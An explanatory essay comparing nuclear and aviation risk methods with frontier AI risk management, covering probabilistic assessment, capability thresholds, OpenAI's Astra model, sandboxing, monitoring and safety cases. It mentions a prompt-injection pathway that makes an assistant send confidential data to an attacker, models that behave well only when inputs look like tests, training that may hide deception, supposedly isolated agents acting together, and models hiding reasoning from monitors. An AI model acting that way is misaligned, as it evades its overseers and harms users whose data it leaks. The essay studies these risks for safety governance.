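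### Replies from the defenders of risk assessment

*Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, a blog post by Collins (2022), replies to Downer's paper *Disowning Fukushima*, which questions the credibility of nuclear risk assessment after the accident. Collins accepts that meltdowns have been more than 100 times as frequent as designers claim for new reactors. But he argues that every engineering failure is a failure of the design's safety assessment, whether probabilistic or deterministic. The Banqiao dam in China, reportedly built for a flood expected once in 1,000 years, failed in 1975. The disaster killed an estimated 230,000 people, and the Chinese rebuilt the dam. Collins asks why engineers may learn from failed dams and bridges but not from failed reactors.

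Dams fail often enough for their record to show how safe they are. By Collins's count, the United States has had about ten dam failures a year on average since 1848. There is much less experience of reactor failures, so estimates of reactor safety have to rely mostly on calculation.

George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer at MIT, offers a more modest defence of quantitative analysis in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003). He argues that it complements traditional safety requirements, that peer review is essential, and that decisions should be risk-informed rather than risk-based. If so, critics who dispute the accuracy of a core damage frequency are disputing a figure that regulators should not rely on alone. This answers Downer and Ramana only where regulators keep the deterministic protections. Where a company uses a low estimate to justify removing one, the accuracy of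 the estimate matters again.

In a 2003 conference talk, *My Favorite Complaints*, Apostolakis acknowledged that because PRA was only one input to decisions, analysts did it less rigorously, which made it more subjective and less important. He also said, largely in agreement with the critics, that the uncertainties that matter come from inadequate models and incompleteness, while the uncertainty in failure rates, which analysts had learned to quantify, rarely matters much.

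### How much one failure can cost

An industry can learn from failures only if society can tolerate them. A plane crash may kill a few hundred people, and the aviation industry learned from many such crashes. Downer argues that decisions about reactors instead assume that a catastrophe will practically never happen.

Collins thinks people exaggerate the harm from nuclear accidents. He notes that about 30 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident, and that a 2006 international report estimated perhaps 4,000 eventual deaths from cancer. He also calls Fukushima a huge financial catastrophe. Even if his death tolls are right, an industry could hardly go through enough of these accidents to reach the safety record of airliners.

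Containments and steel battery boxes can limit the harm from a failure, provided engineers have correctly judged how much energy it can release. Most aircraft systems have no such barrier, which is one reason aviation depends so heavily on preventing failures.

### Deliberate attack

Attackers, unlike storms, look for the weakest part of a plant. If random faults could cause an accident in ten equally likely ways, fixing nine of them would cut that risk by 90%, but it may do nothing to stop an attacker who knows about the tenth. Attackers can also make several parts fail at once, so multiplying the parts' separate failure probabilities is misleading. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that attackers often know things that analysts do not, so analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do.

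The NRC's safety goals exclude sabotage for a similar reason. According to the policy, as quoted in *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), there is no basis for measuring this risk, and deterministic rules cover it instead. The main rule, section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a "design-basis threat", the attack that a plant's security must defeat. It describes well-trained attackers who may work in several teams, carry automatic weapons, use vehicle bombs and have help from an insider. It also covers cyberattacks. The more detailed description of the attackers is secret.

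This has the strengths and weaknesses of a design-basis accident. Guards have a definite opponent to prepare for, and the NRC has tested them with mock attacks, but a real attacker may be stronger. The NRC treats the deliberate crash of a large airliner as beyond the design basis, although since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assess one. Smith and colleagues also discuss a method that ranks attacks by how difficult they would be, which doesn't require estimating how often anyone will attempt them.

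Aviation also separates accidents from attacks. The FAA's failure analysis excludes sabotage, and section 25.795 of the airworthiness rules requires specific protections against attacks on large airliners. The cockpit door must resist intruders and small-arms fire. Designers must provide a place where a bomb would do the least damage, and must separate duplicate systems so that one explosion is unlikely to destroy both. None of these requirements depends on how often attacks occur. The Germanwings crash showed the danger of defining the attacker too narrowly, because the co-pilot used the door meant to stop hijackers to lock the captain out before deliberately crashing the plane.

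The FAA first addressed cyberattacks with special conditions for individual aircraft, including the 787, whose flight systems shared connections with other networks on board. In August 2024 it proposed a general rule that would require manufacturers to identify ways to interfere with an aircraft electronically, assess the danger and protect against it. Like the rules on physical attacks, the proposal sets no required failure rate.

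Both industries also assume that the people who submit an analysis are not trying to deceive the reviewer. Chubu Electric's staff violated that assumption at Hamaoka. Neither a safety goal nor a design-basis threat covers an adversary who deceives the reviewer.

### Warnings

As an industry gets safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from, so airlines study smaller events. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* explains that most flight safety investigators never visit a crash site. They work for airlines and review staff reports of minor incidents, near misses and equipment failures. The NRC's precursor programme does similar work for reactors.

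Learning from small events works best when they follow the same path as a disaster but stop earlier. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was such a warning before Three Mile Island, and so was the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash. A system that fails abruptly once conditions pass a threshold may give no such warning. The first sign of danger may be a calculation, like TEPCO's 2008 tsunami estimate for Fukushima Daiichi, which managers can dismiss more easily than a damaged machine.

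Even when the warnings exist, someone has to recognise them. Only about one in 370 of the event reports the NRC screened for its 1982 precursor report was significant.

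## Probabilistic risk assessment applied to frontier AI

An analyst applying PRA to a reactor or an airliner can start from the failure records of its parts. Developers make frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until the model performs well on its training data. Nobody can break the resulting model into components and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They still think PRA can help, and have adapted it into a procedure with a workbook for assessors.

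### Surveying a model for hazards

The Reactor Safety Study began with initiating events such as a broken pipe. Wisakanto and colleagues begin with properties of the model and its surroundings, in four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in cybersecurity or biology
- affordances, meaning what the model can reach or use, such as the internet
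- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm

For each property, the assessor holds everything else fixed, imagines the property at the highest level plausible for the model, and asks what harm becomes possible. The harm may come from incompetence, as when a model gives a wrong diagnosis, or from competence, as when it writes working malware. A reactor PRA deals mostly with failures, so a similar list of malfunctions for AI would leave out the malware.

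The assessor then traces a pathway from the property to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree. For example, suppose an AI assistant can add outside documents to the files it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to the attacker.

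Each pathway gets one of six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and one of nine likelihood bands. The top band covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. A table converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

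The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of properties, which keeps the worst pathway visible but leaves out the total risk. Reactor analysts estimate total risk by adding the frequencies of accident sequences. If a model has 100 independent pathways to a disaster, each with a chance of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster is about one in 100, but the report card would show the same level as for a model with only one such pathway.

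### Three probabilities multiplied

To estimate how likely a pathway is, the assessor breaks it into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version for misuse:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assessor is 90% sure a model can give useful help with a certain kind of attack. The assessor thinks the chance that someone misuses it within a year is between 5% and 50%, and the chance that the misuse leads to serious harm is between 0.1% and 10%. The lowest and highest results are:

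0.9 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4.5 × 10⁻²

That is between one in 22,000 and one in 22, a thousandfold spread. The likely spread is somewhat narrower, because the result reaches either end only if both inputs are at the extremes of their ranges in the same direction. If every power of ten within each range is equally plausible and the errors are unrelated, the middle 90% of results still spans a factor of about 130. If the government's limit for this scenario were one in 1,000 a year, the estimate would be too uncertain to show whether the model met it.

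Better tests of the model would hardly narrow the range, because even proof that the capability exists would raise the first factor only from 0.9 to 1. Touzet and colleagues point out that published risk estimates are largely limited to measuring capabilities, which are inputs to a risk model, not its output. In this example, nearly all the uncertainty lies in what attackers will do and whether they will succeed. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals for much the same reason.

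### From benchmark scores to cyberattacks

Some researchers have tried to fill in the later steps by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario in which a criminal group tricks an employee of a large company, installs malware and steals money or data. The study covers only one step, the chance that the group successfully creates and deploys the malware.

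The researchers linked this chance to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises with a record of how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. They chose five exercises that had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each exercise, experts had to assume it was the hardest an AI model could solve and estimate the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had 15 minutes per exercise to read about it and to write down, discuss and revise their estimates.

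The starting point was a 25% chance without AI, estimated by professional forecasters. The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models then available, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all the exercises. But the experts disagreed widely. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

A larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered nine kinds of attack from beginning to end. For each, they estimated:

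expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each produce a large increase in total damage. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Similarly, an expert who overestimates each factor by half will overestimate the damage about fivefold.

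The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to provide about 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In the method, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes in full, experts make estimates individually, discuss them, and then estimate again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

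By these estimates, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. For those two, the simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which cut off some of the rare, very costly attacks that had raised the average. That part of the reduction comes from how the AI model answered, and is not evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous.

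Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The humans were not necessarily right, since one of them gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

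The NRC also uses expert judgment to estimate reactor risks, but reactor analysts can check some of these estimates against equipment records. Murray and colleagues had much less data to check theirs against, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

### Who would set a limit

Touzet and colleagues describe one way to use such estimates, in which developers model the risks of their systems, independent experts audit the risk models, and a regulator compares the results with limits set in advance before allowing deployment. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help set limits. These are diagrams of linked events whose probabilities analysts can update as evidence arrives.

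The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to estimate severe risks, but the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A developer could therefore describe a disaster as "unlikely" without giving a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that there is no agreement on what they are.

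*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, collects several limits from other fields that give a sense of scale. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that AI smarter than humans could cause human extinction, but the views are the author's own.

| Field | Highest accepted risk | What the limit covers |
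| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil and gas, well-run American companies | Very roughly 1 in 10,000 a year | One death from a single source of risk |
| Crewed spaceflight, NASA | 1 in 270 per mission | Death of the crew |
| Manhattan Project, physicist Arthur Compton's personal limit | 3 in 1,000,000 | The first nuclear weapons igniting the atmosphere |

Regulators would also have to specify what a limit for AI applies to. Suppose a government tolerates one AI-enabled disaster in 10,000 years. If ten developers each have ten scenarios that could cause such a disaster, dividing the limit equally allows each scenario 10⁻⁶ a year. The most optimistic result of the three-factor example is 45 times higher. If the government instead limited only the risk that each new model adds, a developer could release a new model every few months, stay within the limit each time, and still add a lot of risk over several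 years.

The MIRI essay's author knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk left after its safeguards. The cyber estimates come from researchers, many of them at SaferAI. Murray, who led both cyber studies, also co-wrote the papers by Touzet and colleagues and by Jackson and colleagues. Because the four papers share an author, their agreement that AI needs quantitative risk models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent papers would be.

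### A list with no natural end

Jackson and colleagues argue that reactor and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this is impossible for general-purpose AI because it operates in open-ended settings. This overstates the contrast a little, since reactor analysts also missed important failures. Still, a reactor does one job at one site, while people use the same AI model for medical advice, programming and fraud.

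Wisakanto and colleagues concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. Their categories help an assessor decide where to look, which should reduce the number of omissions but cannot show how many remain. Murray and colleagues have a related problem with attacks that nobody carries out today. They multiply the existing number of attackers by an estimate of how much AI raises it, so the result for these attacks is always zero. An analyst who thinks AI will make a new kind of attack possible has to guess the number of attackers directly.

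### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model are an obvious source of common-cause failure, and a developer may run thousands of them. Suppose a company uses one copy to write software and three more to check it, and each checker misses a certain kind of security flaw once in 100 times. If the misses are independent, all three checkers miss the flaw once in a million times. But if one in ten of each checker's misses comes from a blind spot that all the copies share, all three miss it about once in 1,000 times.

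The fraction of failures that are shared may be much higher than one in ten, because identical copies with similar instructions will tend to make the same mistakes. The copy that writes the software may also have the checkers' blind spots and produce the flaws they miss. Aviation regulators faced this problem with several computers running the same program, and chose not to assign the program a failure rate.

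Running many copies of a model helps attackers, because a trick that defeats the safeguards of one copy will probably work on the others. But a developer that runs all the copies itself can correct them all at once. It cannot do this for copies that other people have already downloaded.

Using different models as checkers would help, but models from different companies may share training data and methods. Wisakanto and colleagues say analysts most need methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems, because current approaches often assess one system at a time.

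### Short records and tests that may mislead

AI developers can measure common failures directly, because people use their models so often. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. If 20 frontier models are in service at any time, the industry accumulates 20 model-years of experience a year. To be 95% confident that a model causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years of service, analysts would need about 3,000 model-years without a disaster, which would take 150 years. Aircraft designs change slowly, but developers replace AI models within months, so nearly all of that record would describe models no longer in use.

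Developers therefore rely on tests before release. Wisakanto and colleagues note that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, since testers may not have found the right way to ask. They add that testing gets harder as models get better at detecting tests and adapting to them.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test reveals such a tendency nine times out of ten, with no false alarms. If the model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls to about 1%. Now suppose the model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, and half the tests are recognizable as tests. The test then reveals the tendency only 45% of the time, and a model that passes still has about a 6% chance of having it.

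Aviation's formula for hidden faults assumes that an inspection finds them, because a faulty valve does not change its behaviour when a mechanic looks at it. The MIRI essay warns that AI developers may create hidden faults themselves. Training a model until it passes tests for deception may make it honest, or it may make the model better at deceiving without failing the tests, which would hide a fault that the tests had previously detected.

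### Rankings before totals

Defenders of PRA can reply that it was useful for reactors long before anyone trusted its overall risk estimates, because it identified weaknesses such as small leaks and the pair of valves at Surry.

Murray and colleagues hope for similar benefits. They think their results can help set priorities, and that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree. Their models suggest, for example, that AI helps attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, although the results varied a lot between scenarios. A security team could use such results to decide which defences to strengthen first.

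But a ranking can be wrong even if every total is only moderately wrong. In a reactor PRA, the same pump failure rate appears in many accident sequences, so an error in it affects them all similarly. The simulated cybersecurity experts were close to the human experts on probabilities but gave lower quantities, so their errors could affect some attacks more than others. Suppose AI raises the damage from one kind of attack fourfold, by making it more likely to succeed, and the damage from another sixfold, by attracting more attackers. If the simulated experts get the first right but estimate the second 70% too low, they will report a fourfold and a 1.8-fold increase, and the less affected attack will appear to be the more affected.

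Comparisons within one scenario are more reliable. In the three-factor example, a safeguard that stops half of all misuse halves both the lowest and highest estimates, so a developer can see the relative benefit without knowing the total. This assumes attackers don't find a way around the safeguard.

### A reliability engineer's assessment

The MIRI essay, written by an engineer, argues that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the most serious danger, the long-term effects of AI smarter than humans, because there is no past experience of such AI. The essay still places this danger on a risk matrix, the chart of likelihood and severity that the oil industry uses. It takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome. For likelihood, it uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, 5% to 10%, though the engineer's own estimate is much higher. It concludes that a mature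 industry facing such a risk would stop work at once.

The essay also estimates that an international ban on AI smarter than humans might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in research on controlling such AI might cut it by another factor of 10. If both had the largest estimated effect, the survey's figure would fall to between 5 and 10 in 100,000, still about 17 to 33 times Compton's limit.

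These are not PRA results, because the survey collected opinions about an outcome without the sequence of events an analyst would need to find the weakest step, and the reductions are the author's rough guesses. The author also admits that the comparison covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and ignores the benefits of AI. Even so, the survey figure would have to be more than 10,000 times too high for the risk to fall below Compton's limit. The case for stopping therefore does not depend on a precise estimate, though it assumes that some of the experts' worry is justified and that the benefits do not outweigh the risk.

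The author's narrower request, which does not depend on the survey, is for developers to state how much risk they think remains after their safeguards, as refinery engineers do for their managers. A company that releases a model as safe enough has already accepted some level of risk, and it could at least say which of Wisakanto and colleagues' broad bands that risk falls into.

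## Design-basis methods applied to frontier AI

AI developers decide which safeguards a model needs without first calculating its risk. They name a few kinds of catastrophe, describe the abilities that would let a model contribute to one, and promise safeguards for any model that has those abilities. Early reactor licensing worked in much the same way, with a fixed list of accidents.

### If a model can do this

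The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments under which, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and must delay release or further development until it does. The main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get that help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR later counted twelve such policies.

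Capability X is a capability threshold. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on a threshold, just as the AEC could require emergency cooling without settling how often pipes break. But a threshold provides only part of what a design-basis accident does. For a pipe break, engineers could calculate whether the fuel cladding would stay below the 2,200°F limit. Crossing a capability threshold means only that safeguards are due, and developers have no agreed standard for judging whether those safeguards are good enough.

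The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four severe risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Aesop Academy (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the same four and explains how the company's practices fit the code and California law.

OpenAI's older and more detailed *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach, has a different list of risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, reports thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Manipulation is on the European list but not on this one. OpenAI therefore works from two lists, and neither comes from a calculation of which risks are largest.

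### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three Mile Island and the two 737 MAX crashes would fall well below that line, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

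On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and gives no test scores. The company still applied its strictest security requirements to work on Astra and paused much of that work until it could meet them.

One requirement was to isolate risky programs from the internet. OpenAI designed the controls so that compromising any one program or supporting service would not be enough to break the isolation, which is the single-failure criterion applied to a computer network. Another requirement was automated monitoring whenever Astra used tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.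 A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI left a margin for error in its tests by assuming that Astra was over the threshold, much as an analyst of a pipe break assumes the reactor is running at 102% power. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg Government that the company had adopted a similar policy in December 2025, when it began planning as though new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

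| | Large pipe break | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed case | Sudden break of the largest pipe | A model able to carry out severe cyberattacks |
| Who chose it | The Atomic Energy Commission | OpenAI |
| Test | A calculation set out in regulations | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Pass mark | Five published limits | OpenAI's judgment that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Margin | Extra power, extra decay heat, one failed component | Treating a possibly Critical model as Critical |

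Nobody can say how large OpenAI's margin is. The margin protects against underestimating the model's ability but not against overestimating the safeguards. Critical is the framework's highest level, so there is no stricter category for a model far beyond it. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

### Choosing the list

The safety engineers Bloomfield and Rushby examined the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and found no explanation of how the hazards in them had been selected. Well-known studies of AI in healthcare, law and education had identified very different hazards, such as unfair treatment. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend an open assessment across many uses, partly because a minor risk may become intolerable when millions of people face it every day.

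They also consider whether AI could have true design-basis events, meaning justified worst cases that bound all the others. Their examples for a nuclear plant include the largest credible tsunami, and Fukushima shows how badly judgments about what is credible can go wrong. They say it may be difficult to list enough events to cover the possibilities for AI.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the pre-release tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This worked because the failures, like minor incidents in aviation, were small enough to learn from. A developer cannot count on that with a more capable model.

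A list of dangerous models can also miss dangers that no model poses on its own. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that several models together, or one model inside a larger system, might trigger a catastrophe. She also objects that developers have not rigorously justified their numerical thresholds, and that nobody holds them accountable for classifying a dangerous model as safe.

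Developers may soon draw up the list of risks jointly. The commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to gain an advantage by dropping a risk, but the companies would still choose their own tests. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). California already requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which allows outsiders to criticise a list but doesn't give them a say in it.

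### Specifying the attacker

To guard against misuse, AI developers could specify an attacker, as nuclear regulators do with the design-basis threat. OpenAI's biological threshold is a start. A model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help to "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help is measured against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as more capable models become common.

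This specification identifies the attacker but not their capabilities. A fuller one would cover the attacker's money, time, number of accounts, access to other models and help from an insider. Testers could then play the attacker to determine whether the safeguards pass or fail.

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safeguard blocks 99.9% of harmful requests, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one gets through is:

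10 attempts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Closing an account after ten harmful requests would help against an attacker with one account but would do little to stop one who can open 100.

Someone attacking a nuclear plant has to travel to it and rarely gets a second try, whereas someone misusing an AI model can do it from anywhere and try repeatedly. Anyone who steals a copy of the model no longer faces the developer's safeguards, so the threat specification has to include theft. A threshold based on novices also does not cover models that help only experts.

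Secrecy would also be a problem. The NRC keeps the details of its hypothetical attacker secret, but it is a public body and tests the plants' guards itself. If an AI company kept its own specification secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had chosen an attacker it knew it could beat.

### Proving that a component is safe

Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI with provable components and mechanisms people can interpret, because today's models are too opaque for hard guarantees against the most severe events. Until that research succeeds, AI regulation would have to rely on probabilities for events where other industries demand a guarantee.

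In one proposal of this kind, Guaranteed Safe AI, engineers write a formal specification of what must never happen and a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings. A verifier then uses the model to check that the system meets the specification.

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre tank that must never overflow. The inlet delivers at most 20 litres a minute. A small separate program checks the level every minute and holds the valve shut until the next check if there are more than 980 litres in the tank. One minute of full flow brings the level to 1,000 litres at most if the tank held 980 or less at the check, and nothing flows in if it held more. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI does, and the proof doesn't require understanding the AI.

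Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard, and recommend guards where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Reactor protection works this way, by monitoring a few pressures, temperatures and flows without modelling everything in the core. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that most AI developers instead rely on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

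But the proof holds only if its description of the tank is accurate. If rain also comes in at 5 litres a minute, the level can go from 980 to 1,005 in one minute, even though every step of the proof is correct. TEPCO's tsunami calculations had the same weakness, because they were reasonable only for the earthquakes they included. Bloomfield and Rushby count eight steps in engineering a critical system and say that Guaranteed Safe AI addresses only three. One of the missing steps is checking that the requirements cover every hazard, and they blame failures in that step for modern aircraft accidents.

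A specification for a general-purpose model is also hard to write. Engineers can define exactly when a tank overflows, but not what counts as helping someone build a weapon, because the same chemistry answer may serve both a student and a poisoner. The developer Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. Proofs are more promising for narrow tasks, and for the equipment and software around a model.

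### Limits on what a model can reach

Reactor designers can treat a break in the largest coolant pipe as the worst leak a plant must withstand. AI has no equivalent, because no known physical law limits how persuasive a model's messages or how destructive its programs can be. A developer therefore will not find a worst case by examining the model itself.

A developer can limit what a model has access to, including computing power, networks, permissions and money. If an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself) can spend only from an account holding $10,000, it cannot spend more than that, whether it is mistaken, tricked or malicious. If 100 copies each have such an account, they can spend $1 million in total, so the developer has to set the limit for all the copies together.

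OpenAI now limits its models during training in this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company believes frontier training should have no live internet access. The company runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), adds barriers around the whole computing cluster, and has its strongest models try to break out.

Such limits are less certain than the diameter of a pipe, because software enforces them and a capable model may find a flaw in it. METR's August 2026 investigation of a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had acted together. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and now also monitors all internal use of models with tools. The incident also gives reason to doubt that the single-failure criterion is enough here, because an agent that gets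 past one safeguard may then attack the next.

Developers also have to relax the limits when they release a model, since customers want agents that can browse the internet and use their files. Even when a model is isolated, people can act on its advice.

Another option is to limit the model's ability. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system that fully shares human intentions could escape control if it went far beyond what people can understand. This resembles licensing a reactor up to a certain power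 and raising the limit once the owner has shown that the cooling is adequate.

Reactor power is easy to define. For AI, OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. It is calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If these were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is:

∛(2 × 4 × 8) = 4

The model's perplexity was four, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot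 verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Safety cases

A developer that uses thresholds, guards and limits together still has to judge whether they are enough. A safety case sets out that judgment as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York. Anthropic would ideally like an AI safety case to end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, which would combine the deterministic and probabilistic methods.

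Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models. As quoted by Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will examine four claims, which amount to:

- Training did not encourage the models to undermine human control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke them to try.
- They have not tried during use inside the company.
- If they reasoned about trying, monitors could detect it.

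If all four claims are true, there is good reason to think the models are not secretly working against their developer. But the claims are not independent. If a model can hide its reasoning, the fourth claim is false, and good results on the second and third become much less reassuring.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases after development, to justify a release. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. In one AI example, Feakins and colleagues found a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, along with evidence, but no argument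 connecting the evidence to the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to develop safety cases, worry most about complacency and confirmation bias. They want a safety case's authors to record every doubt about its argument and either answer it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also think testing a model from the outside, such as by red-teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave, gives very low confidence. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its authors do not set out to find every route to harm or estimate how likely each is. They want developers to build the risk model first and use it in the safety case.

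In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

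Starting during training partly answers the York objection, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. In November OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

The guidelines also try to counter confirmation bias. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, a colleague must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically, which is safer than relying on staff to stop it. A new problem that undermines the safety case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

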